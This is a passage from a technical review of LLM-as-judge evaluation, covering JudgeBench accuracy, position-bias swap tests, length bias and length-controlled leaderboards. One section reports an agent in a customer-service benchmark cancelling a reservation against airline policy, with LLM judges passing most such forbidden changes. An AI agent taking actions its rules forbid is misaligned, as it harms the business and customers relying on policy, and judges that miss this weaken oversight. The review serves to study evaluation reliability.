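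The same preference helps when the aim is to rank models. The larger judges in the study consistently identified the better model of a pair, and even those with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so more than 90% of the time. But the judges were much less useful for picking answers to individual problems. Even with the best judge, using its choices was less than one percentage point more accurate on average than using the better model alone. Having the judge also solve the problem and taking a majority vote of the three answers worked at least as well on average.

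### Pairs with an objectively correct answer

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a test in which style gives the judge as little help as possible. They started with hard questions that a program can mark, including college exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and coding problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so they were similar in style. A second model checked the marking so that a correct answer with unusual formatting would not count as wrong. This process produced 350 pairs.

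Each judge saw every pair in both orders. It scored a point if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with a prompt to write its own answer first. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 81% at its highest setting. Several models trained as judges scored below 40%.

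GPT-4o was probably better at the task than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe it as only slightly better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. Guessing reaches 50% only if the judge sticks with the same arbitrary answer when the order changes. A judge that tossed a coin separately for each order would be right both times on only 25% of the pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. The scores below 50% therefore don't mean that those judges preferred wrong answers.

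The models judged pairs about as accurately as they solved the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% of the questions and judged 64% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 55% and judged 57% correctly. The two rates differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems but judged 75% of those pairs correctly, while Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of those pairs correctly. Finding a mistake in a calculation may be easier than doing the calculation, whereas a program can look right and still fail on an unusual input. The size of the coding difference is uncertain because there were only 42 coding pairs.

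The researchers also made 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 57% to 54%. A judge does worse on questions it can't answer reliably itself, so a benchmark built from one model's mistakes can be much harder for that model than for others.

### What stronger judges have changed

Norman and colleagues gave the JudgeBench pairs to the same 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. The table shows results for some of the judges.

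| Judge | Released | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Kappa nearly doubled on JudgeBench from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 but hardly changed on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and second to last on JudgeBench. Raw agreement shows the same contrast, ranging from 65% to 96% on JudgeBench and from 79% to 85% on MT-Bench, so the contrast doesn't depend on how kappa treats ties.

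Better automated judges have therefore removed much of the disagreement caused by their inability to check an answer, but little of the disagreement on MT-Bench, where most questions are open-ended and the answers come from models from 2023 or earlier. A 2026 frontier model can presumably understand nearly all of those answers, so the remaining disagreement probably has other causes, such as noise in the human votes or different priorities between human and automated judges.

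Judges scored against human votes have little room to improve. Labelers agree with each other 81% of the time, so if their errors are independent, a perfect judge would agree with them about 89% of the time, and the best judges already reach 85%. JudgeBench takes its labels from answer keys, so a judge can score close to 100%.

The gains on JudgeBench are limited as evidence, though. Norman and colleagues counted one judgment per pair, which is more lenient than the original rule. GPT-4o reached 67% in their study and 57% in the original, so newer scores aren't directly comparable with the early ones. The questions come from public benchmarks, so some judges may also have seen them in training. On the other hand, the lack of extended reasoning may have lowered some scores.

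The wrong answers in JudgeBench are GPT-4o's. A judge that solves these questions easily will find GPT-4o's mistakes, but it may not find the mistakes of a model as strong as itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored only 45% on pairs built from its own answers. To learn whether a current judge can assess current models, an evaluator would need to build new pairs in the same way from those models' answers.

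A model's JudgeBench score is also weak evidence of how well it judges work that has no answer key. Leading models still scored near chance on the research proposals in *TASTE*, for instance.

### Fixed criteria and agent transcripts

Two studies from 2026 show how much a judge's assessment depends on the information it receives. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on obscure facts about which sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the question, the list of verified answers and detailed grading rules. It decided whether each response included all the verified answers, some of them, or none. A response with a clear error also failed.

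Three people graded the responses of four frontier models by the same criteria as the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge gave the same grade as they did on 90% to 93% of each model's responses, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. Yet when GPT-5.6 Sol took the test, it gave all the verified answers to only 45% of the questions. Because the grading prompt contained the missing facts, it could grade responses to questions that it couldn't fully answer.

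The four models were also fairly close. Human graders found that they completely answered 35% to 44% of the questions, and the judge ranked them in the same order. The judge was slightly too generous to all four, by 1.4 percentage points on average, but this hardly affected the differences between them. Grading each response against fixed criteria avoids deciding which of two similar responses is better.

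*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found much lower agreement on a different task, tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. An AI agent talks to a customer and can change records in a database, for instance by canceling a reservation. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one, while an LLM judge read the transcript and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Over 2,160 conversations, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it matched the benchmark's score only 56.2% of the time.

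In one case, an airline's agent canceled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The conversation went smoothly and the judge passed it, even though the database was now wrong. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases of forbidden changes among 120 conversations, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. Adding the policy document to its prompt did not help. A stronger judge passed six. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly, which looks more like a stricter cutoff than a better ability to tell forbidden changes from correct actions.

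A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database when it should not have. The comparison is uneven because the program used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether each task called for a change. A company with real customers would rarely have such a key. The benchmark's score is also imperfect, since an agent can break a rule and still leave the database in the correct final state.

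The figures of over 90% and 56% measure different skills. The first judge had the right answers and applied the same rules as the people it was compared with. The second had to infer the result from a conversation, and its judgments were compared with a score from a database. Repeating the second judge's evaluation could not reveal that it lacked information, because the same information was missing each time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) likewise reports that two locally run judges repeated their own scores 97% and 92% of the time but agreed with people only to a limited extent.

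Agents' work is not inherently too hard for LLM judges to assess. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) divided agents' tasks into specific requirements, and its judge differed from human graders on 3.6% of 941 decisions, barely more than the 3.3% on which two runs of the same judge differed. In *ShellBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol matched the human consensus on 89.9% of 278 decisions, each about a single criterion. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so it tended to be too strict, unlike Im's judge.

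High agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee the right result for a whole task. If an agent must meet all ten of a task's criteria and the judge has a 90% chance of being right on each, the judge will get all ten right only 35% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. An evaluator who reports whole-task scores should therefore also check agreement on those scores.

### Testing the judge on the questions

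An evaluator can test whether a judge understands the content by having it answer the questions before it judges other answers. The judge should do this in a separate session, because its own wrong answer could mislead it later. It should attempt each question several times, since a single correct answer may be luck. The evaluator marks the attempts against a verified reference, then measures the judge's agreement with people separately for the questions it usually answered correctly and those it did not.

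The pairs on questions the judge answers correctly should have similar quality gaps to the pairs on questions it gets wrong. Otherwise, both models may have given equally bad answers to the questions the judge gets wrong, and the evaluator would mistake disagreement over close pairs for the judge's ignorance. Using only pairs with one right and one wrong answer largely avoids this. The evaluator can then repeat the judging with the verified reference answer in the prompt.

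| | No reference | Verified reference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answered correctly (300 pairs) | 88% | 93% |
| Judge answered incorrectly (100 pairs) | 56% | 87% |
| All pairs | 80% | 92% |

Without a reference, overall agreement looks respectable at 80%, but the judge is close to guessing on the questions it can't answer. Providing the reference removes most of the difference, so missing knowledge was the main cause. If agreement in the second row had stayed near 56%, the evaluator would need to look for another cause, such as unreliable human labels or a strong bias.

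The split also helps explain a fall in agreement over time. Suppose the next test set is harder, and the judge can answer only half of its questions. If agreement within each group stays the same, the overall rate without a reference will fall from 80% to 72%, even though the pairs are no closer and the judge is no worse. The extra work is modest because the judge needs to answer each question only once or a few times, however many models the evaluator compares on it.

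For essays, research proposals and other work without a single right answer, the evaluator can plant a serious error in a copy of a strong answer and see whether the judge prefers the original. The two versions have almost the same style and length, so a judge that chooses correctly must have noticed the error. A judge that passes this test may still miss the mistakes that strong models make by themselves, which may be harder to spot than those an evaluator thinks to insert.

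## Measuring position bias when answers are close

A judge that understands both answers may still favor one because of its position in the prompt, and this bias matters most when the answers are close in quality. The standard precaution is to judge every pair in both orders, which also lets an evaluator measure the bias.

### The swap test

Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y twice, with X first in one run and Y first in the other. If it picks the first answer both times, it has chosen X once and Y once. The evaluator groups all the pairs by their two verdicts, as in this invented result for 200 pairs.

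| The two verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer wins both times | 120 |
| Tie both times | 10 |
| First slot wins both times | 40 |
| Second slot wins both times | 10 |
| First slot wins once, tie once | 14 |
| Second slot wins once, tie once | 6 |

Position consistency is 65% if ties in both orders count as consistent, and 60% if only wins count. Of the 70 inconsistent pairs, 54 lean toward the first slot and 16 toward the second, a net lean of 38 pairs, or 19% of all pairs. If the 70 had split evenly, consistency would still be 65% but the net lean would be zero, so an evaluator should report both consistency and net lean.

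A verdict can also change when nothing about the prompt does. The evaluator should therefore repeat some identical prompts and compare the two rates of change. For a judge that must pick a winner, let $p_1$ be the probability that X wins when it comes first and $p_2$ the probability that it wins when it comes second. Two runs in opposite orders pick different answers with probability $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$. Two runs in the same order do so with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ or $2p_2(1-p_2)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the swap rate leaves

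$$F_{\text{swap}} - F_{\text{repeat}} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

A judge that picks at random changes its choice half the time, whether the answers are repeated in the same order or swapped, so the difference between the two rates is 0. A judge that always picks the first answer shown never changes its choice on a repeat and always changes it after a swap, so the difference is 1.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used a model called JEV to replicate political science studies. Repeating 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, while swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Most of the changes therefore came from the order. JEV favored the second position in one study and had almost no average preference in the other, even though swapping changed the winner about equally often in both.

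Measuring position bias requires repeated runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output reproducible. Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at this setting in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Two runs of the most stable judge disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons, while two runs of the least stable disagreed on up to 9.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the disagreements came from a small group of comparisons on which any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

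Ayyagari also swapped the order for one pair of models and found that repeat runs disagreed about equally often in both orders. This doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would never disagree with itself in either order. The same model won overall in both orders, which is better evidence against position bias. But the pair was Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, so we can infer little about close pairs from this result.

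### Fifteen judges and 22 tasks

In *Judging the Judges* (2024, revised November 2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues applied the swap test to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The study covers more than 150,000 judgments of answers from 30 models on MT-Bench's eight tasks and ten models on 14 tasks from DevBench, a software development benchmark. The judges always compared these answers with Vicuna-13B's on MT-Bench and a human's on DevBench, which produced a wide range of quality gaps.

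The table shows some of the judges. Repetition stability is the average share of three identical runs that gave the most common verdict. The lean ranges from −1 (always toward the first slot) to 1 (always toward the second).

| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Lean, MT-Bench | Lean, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 82% | 76% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
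| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 82% | 83% | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 80% | 89% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 76% | 80% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 70% | 69% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 57% | 23% | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The paper's main text and appendix disagree about which benchmark allowed ties, so the two consistency columns are hard to compare.

Shi and colleagues are broadly right to conclude from the high repetition stability that position bias is not random variation, but there is more noise than one might expect from a score of 0.96. One dissenting verdict in three lowers a prompt's score to 0.67, so an average of 0.96 means that about 12% of prompts had a dissenting verdict. Two identical runs would therefore disagree on about 8% of prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was inconsistent on 18% of MT-Bench pairs, so noise could account for nearly half of its inconsistency.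 Noise explains almost none of GPT-4o's 24% inconsistency.

Four of the judges also picked the best of three answers. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% to 68% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 70% to 34%. Some fall is expected, because a judge now has to pick the same answer in three orders.

The researchers measured the quality gap from win rates to see what affects consistency. A model got a full point when its answer won in both orders and half a point for a tie or an inconsistent pair. The gap was the distance between its win rate and 50%. Consistency rose with this gap for every judge. In a regression on the MT-Bench results, omitting the gap increased the unexplained variation in consistency by 25%, while omitting answer length increased it by only 0.1%.

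The lean was less closely related to the gap. It stayed near zero for the GPT models at every gap, while for the Claude models it generally grew as the gap shrank. Exceptions were common, and many individual results lay far from the fitted curves.

### A gap measure that depends on consistency

The win-rate measure has a circularity problem. Suppose one model wins *W* of *n* pairs in both orders and its opponent wins *L*. The remaining pairs count as half a win each, so

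$$\text{gap} = \left|\frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}(n - W - L)}{n} - \frac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|W - L|}{2n}$$

*W* + *L* cannot exceed the number of consistent pairs, so the gap is at most half the position consistency. A gap of 0.4 therefore requires a consistency of at least 80%, regardless of why the judge is inconsistent.

For example, suppose two judges compare the same two models' answers to 100 questions. When either judge picks the same answer in both orders, it favors the stronger model 80% of the time. One judge is consistent on 90 pairs, which gives 72 wins to 18 and a gap of 0.27. The other is consistent on 50, which gives 40 wins to 10 and a gap of 0.15. A plot of these results would show consistency rising with the gap, even though both judges saw the same answers.

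Chance can create the same pattern for a single judge. The regressions appear to treat each combination of judge, answering model and task as one data point, so each point would cover only ten questions on MT-Bench. If one of the leading model's wins becomes an inconsistent pair by chance, consistency falls by ten percentage points and the gap falls by 0.05.

The published relationship between consistency and the quality gap is therefore probably too strong, though the figures don't show by how much. Human ratings collected without the judge's verdicts would settle whether consistency rises with the gap. Measuring how much of the remaining inconsistency is noise would also require repeating the same prompts.

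*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used such ratings for 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Six fairly small models judged pairs of these texts in both orders. The table shows their consistency for the quarter of pairs that people rated closest and the quarter that people rated furthest apart.

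| Judge | Passages: close | Passages: far | Essays: close | Essays: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

Consistency was higher on the far pairs in all twelve cases, so the effect is not just a product of how Shi and colleagues defined the gap. However, the texts were not chatbot answers, and larger judges might show a smaller effect.

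The direction of the position bias depended on the task. When GPT-5.4 mini was inconsistent, it favored the first slot 97% of the time on passages but only 3% on essays. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and use the result to correct its verdicts on another.

Inconsistency on close pairs did little harm to rankings. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of all passage pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on 78%, yet their rankings of the passages correlated almost equally with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the twelve cases, the accuracy of a judge's ranking correlated at 0.90 with its consistency on far pairs but at only 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs. This is reassuring for someone ranking texts of widely varying quality, but less so for someone ranking similar models on a leaderboard, where close pairs matter more, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge.

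### Answers of nearly equal quality

In an early test from 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, so the two answers would be close in quality, and asked judges to compare them. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, favored the first slot on 30% and favored the second on 5%. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict on only 24% and favored the first slot on 75%. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56% and made it favor the second slot more often than the first, so part of its original preference was for the name "Assistant A".

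Two answers from one model can differ in quality. Consistency was 86% on mathematics and coding questions but 36% on humanities questions, perhaps because a model can get a calculation right once and wrong the next time.

GPT-4 also judged GPT-3.5's answers against those of three other models. It was consistent on 67.5% of pairs with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B, by far the weakest of the three. With 80 questions per comparison, the standard error is about five points for the two lower figures, so only the LLaMA-13B result clearly differs from the 65% consistency on near-identical answers.

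A clone pair shows the judge the same answer twice, so the gap between the two is exactly zero. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) gave each of three judges 4,000 clone pairs. Qwen3.5-9B called 99.6% of them ties and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 95.8%, but Nemotron-3-Nano called only 42.3% ties and, on average, strongly favored the answer shown first.

Clone pairs can miss a bias, because a judge may call a tie just because the two texts are identical. The researchers also had the judges compare 500 pairs in both orders on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favor the first slot. A real preference for one answer changes sign when the order changes, so averaging the two verdicts leaves only the bias. The bias was 0.89 for Nemotron and −0.33 for both DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek and Qwen favored the second slot even though they had called nearly all the clone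 pairs ties.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare one pair of answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. When scoring the answers separately, the judges rated them almost equally, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common one, but this dissent varied widely across questions. GPT-4o-mini was unanimous on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 10, while each judge had more than 20% dissent on 8 questions. The judges were often inconsistent on different questions. On one mathematics problem, GPT-4o-mini had 46% dissent and GPT-4.1-mini had none. At temperature 0, average dissent fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

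These figures don't separate noise from position bias, because the order of the answers varied at random between trials. The paper also describes answer A both as the one shown first and as the one GPT-4o-mini wrote. A unanimous vote for A would mean extreme position bias under the first description but a perfectly stable preference under the second. This casts doubt on the reported finding that GPT-4o-mini favors the first slot, which is based on majorities for A on 21 of 29 questions.

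### Position bias in current judges

Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They define it as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half, so favoring the first slot on some pairs offsets favoring the second on others. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict after 18.1% of swaps, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B at 18.9%. Qwen nearly always repeated its verdicts on identical prompts and MiniMax did so less often, so noise probably explains more of MiniMax's changes. Qwen's bias of 0.192 is hard to reconcile with the definition because, without ties, changes on 18.9% of pairs could move the first slot's share by at most 9.5 percentage points.

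A wide gap in quality makes a judge more consistent only if the judge can detect it. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively wrong, the average rate of changed verdicts rose from 9.9% to 17.3%. But it fell for the two most accurate judges on that benchmark, from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Other recent tests found more inconsistency:

- On advertising in chatbot answers, the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* failed the swap test 31% of the time on average, and the best failed 24% of the time.
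- On research proposals, *Ideation Arena* (2026) found consistency between 71% and 93% for ten judges, and 45% for GPT-4o.
- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency of 25% to 76% for three smaller models.

The tasks and tie rules differ, so these figures don't show whether position bias is rising or falling. A low figure on one task also may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, the model chose the second slot in both orders on 794 of the 908 pairs where order affected its verdict, and the first slot in both orders on only one.

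### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Uncorrected position bias can decide which answer wins. Gondara and colleagues had judges compare every pair of answers to a prompt, always putting the answer listed earlier in the first slot. On prompts with four answers, Nemotron's overall choice was the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek's was the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time. Without position bias, each figure would have been about 25%.

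An evaluator can assign the order at random, judge both orders and call conflicts ties, or judge both orders and average the probabilities that the model gives each answer. These remedies have the same expected result. With random order, X wins with probability $(p_1 + p_2)/2$. If X gets one point for winning in both orders and half a point for a conflict, its expected score is

$$p_1 p_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)\right] = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}$$

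Averaging the model's probabilities gives the same value if those probabilities match how often the model picks each answer. When the answers are equally good, $p_1 + p_2 = 1$ and the expected score is 50%, so all three methods remove the average position bias. The next table shows what remains at a quality gap of 0.25, using the discrimination model with σ = 1 and independent noise in each run.

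| Bias | Better answer wins when first | Better answer wins when second | Conflicts | Better answer's score after any remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 40% | 55% | 59% |
| 1 | 89% | 23% | 72% | 56% |
| 2 | 99% | 4% | 95% | 51% |

A bias of 0.5 determines many individual verdicts but barely affects the final score. If the answers are shown in random order, even a perfect human judge would agree with this judge's single verdicts only one percentage point less often than with an unbiased judge's. Moderate position bias is therefore a poor explanation for a large fall in agreement when the order is random. With a bias of 2, the score stays near 50% under all three remedies, consistent with the loss of sensitivity that Liu and colleagues found.

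With a bias of 0.5 and 500 pairs, judging each pair in both orders gives a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for judging each pair once in random order, but it takes twice as many judgments. If more questions are available, judging 1,000 pairs once in random order is nearly as precise, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Counting conflicts as ties also moves win rates closer to 50% for judges with more conflicts, so Gondara and colleagues only compare win rates from the same judge.

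Averaging a judge's probabilities across both orders preserves some information that its conflicting verdicts leave out. If a model gives X a 97% chance of being better when X comes first and 8% when X comes second, it picks whichever answer comes first, but the average is about 52%, a slight preference for X. This average still understates the preference. If quality and bias add up on a logistic scale, the same judge without the bias would give X about 62%. The method is also often unavailable, because most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not reveal these probabilities.

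A majority vote over repeated runs reduces noise. In Yagubyan's study, 11 votes were enough on average to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. But if every run shows the answers in the same order, voting strengthens the effect of the bias. With a bias of 0.5 toward the first slot and a quality gap of 0.25, a better answer in the second slot wins 40% of single comparisons but only about 25% of 11-vote majorities. Evaluators should therefore split the votes between the two orders.

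Prompt changes can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Adding three examples of good judgments raised GPT-4's consistency on the near-identical answers from 65% to 77.5%, but Zheng and colleagues found that its agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same. The examples also shifted GPT-3.5's bias from the answer shown first to the one shown second. A prompt that made a judge call every close pair a tie would make it perfectly consistent on those pairs without helping it find the better answer.

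## Measuring length bias and separating it from quality

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't expose length bias, because the longer answer stays longer, and shortening it would change its content. Longer answers are also often better, because they explain a step or cover a case that shorter ones leave out. If a judge prefers the longer answer in 65% of pairs, the judge may have a length bias, or the longer answer may be better in about 65% of them.

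People favor long answers too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which users of a chat application choose between two replies. A reply won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than its rival, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Some of that difference presumably reflects better content. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations, both human and LLM judges favored longer responses, with a measured length bias of 12.9% for humans and 17.3% for LLMs.

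### When people and judges lean differently

A judge that shares people's bias agrees with them more often on close pairs, as explained earlier. The effect of a difference in bias depends on its direction and on the quality gap. In the discrimination model with σ = 1, suppose a person has a bias of 0.5 toward the longer answer, and the better answer is longer in half of the pairs.

| Judge's length bias | Agreement at a gap of 0.25 | Agreement at a gap of 2 |
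|---|---|---|
| 0.5 toward the shorter answer | 45% | 93% |
| None | 52% | 94% |
| 0.5 toward the longer answer, like the person | 58% | 93% |
| 1.5 toward the longer answer | 66% | 83% |

On close pairs, a judge that prefers short answers agrees with this person less often than chance. The judge that agrees with them most often on those pairs likes length three times as much as they do, although it picks the better answer only 53% of the time. Its stronger preference for length lowers agreement on clear pairs, where the person mostly follows quality and the judge sometimes still follows length. If agreement has fallen only on close pairs, an excessive preference for length is an unlikely cause, and an aversion to length is a more likely one.

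### Padding an answer without adding content

The most direct test of length bias is to make an answer longer without making it better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original, so that five items became ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 91% of the answers and GPT-4 on 9%. The same judges rated identical answers as ties, so they were responding to the padding. GPT-4 failed on two of only 23 answers, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%.

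Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, ran a larger test on 500 mathematics and science questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each, both with the right result but one less clear, and a model then padded the less clear one. Padding changed 2% of verdicts by GPT-4o and 12% by Qwen2, an open model. Repeating the original prompt changed under 1% of each model's verdicts, so the padding caused nearly all of these changes.

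That design can reveal only a preference for length. A judge that dislikes padding would keep choosing the better, unpadded answer and appear robust. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also point out that the better answer always came first in the original data, so a bias toward the first answer would also have kept the verdict from changing. In October 2026 they repeated the test with the order shuffled and added a second set of prompts in which the better answer was padded. GPT-3.5 Turbo still favored padding, but all five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized it, although the prompt told them to ignore length. When the better answer was padded, these five switched to the worse one often enough to meet the study's criterion for bias, which is at least five more changed verdicts per hundred than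 repetition alone would produce.

Punishing padding may not be a bias. The two answers differed mainly in clarity, and padding can make an answer less clear. No people judged the padded versions, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct.

A large bias can also produce only a modest effect in these tests, because the pairs were easy. The five judges from 2026 picked the better answer 94% to 98% of the time before any padding. Suppose such a judge's accuracy drops from 97% to 87% when the better answer is padded. If padding leaves quality unchanged and all the pairs have the same quality gap, the judge has a bias of about 0.75σ against padding. On a pair with a gap of 0.25σ, the same bias would cut the padded answer's chance of winning from 60% to 31%.

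### Sorting or matching pairs by length

Padding tests use artificial answers. To measure length bias on real ones, an evaluator can compare the judge's accuracy on pairs in which the better answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs in which the better answer is shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the first accuracy minus the second. This method requires reliable labels for which answer is better, and the difference in quality between the paired answers should be similar in both groups.

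The difference also depends on how close the pairs are. A judge with a fixed bias of 0.5 toward length would score 6 points on this measure at a gap of 2 and 37 points at a gap of 0.25. An evaluator who moved from easy pairs to close ones could wrongly conclude that the judge had become far more biased.

Another option is to keep only pairs of nearly equal length, say within 10%. Length can't decide those verdicts, so they show how well the judge separates the answers by quality alone. This leaves a smaller and possibly unusual sample. If one model nearly always writes more than the other, the few matched pairs may come mostly from questions with short factual answers.

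A compromise is to calculate a model's win rate separately for the prompts on which its answer was longer and those on which it was shorter, then average the two. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 720 of 800 prompts and wins 60% of those, but only 40% of the other 80. Its raw win rate is 58% and its balanced rate is 50%. The 80 prompts count for half of the balanced rate, although the win rate on them has a standard error of 5.5 points. This weighting also lets anyone who can manipulate those few prompts change the result.

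### Fitting quality, length and slot together

Regression uses all the pairs. If answer A always comes first, an evaluator can fit

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \beta_Q\,(Q_A - Q_B) + \beta_L \log_2\frac{L_A}{L_B} + \beta_S$$

where *P*(*A*) is the probability that the judge picks A, *Q* is a quality rating from an independent source, and *L* is length. $\beta_L$ is the effect of doubling an answer's length at the same quality, and $\beta_S$ is the lean toward the first slot.

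The example in the table uses invented coefficients of 1 for each point of quality, 1.5 for each doubling of length and 0.2 for being shown first. The table gives the better answer's chance of winning, averaged over both orders.

| Quality gap | Better answer half as long | Same length | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2 points | 62% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.5 points | 27% | 62% | 88% |

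When the shorter answer is better, the longer one wins 8% of the time at a quality gap of 4 and 73% of the time at a gap of 0.5. The length coefficient is the same in every row.

The effect on overall accuracy is smaller, because the bias helps whenever the better answer is also the longer one. If the better answer is longer in half of the pairs, the biased judge is right 58% of the time at a gap of 0.5, compared with 62% for a judge with no length bias. At a gap of 4 the figures are 96% and 98%, so nearly all of the biased judge's fall from 96% to 58% comes from the smaller gap. If the better answer is longer in three quarters of the close pairs, the biased judge is right 73% of the time, more often than the unbiased one. If it is longer in only a quarter, as might happen when a concise new model is better than a wordy old one, the biased judge's accuracy drops to 42%.

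The hard part is finding a suitable rating for *Q*. Human ratings already reflect people's own preference for length, so if they are used for *Q*, $\beta_L$ measures only how much stronger the judge's preference is. This helps explain why the judge disagrees with people, but it doesn't measure the preference they share. A count of the requirements each answer meets would be more neutral. If longer answers tend to be better and the ratings capture quality imperfectly, $\beta_L$ will include some of the effect of the quality that the ratings missed.

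### Length-controlled leaderboards

Two well-known leaderboards use regressions of this kind, but without separately rating each answer's quality. On the first, AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers did not at first correct for length, because people in their data had a similar preference for longer answers. Once developers were competing for places on the leaderboard, they could easily raise a model's rank by making its answers longer.

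To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

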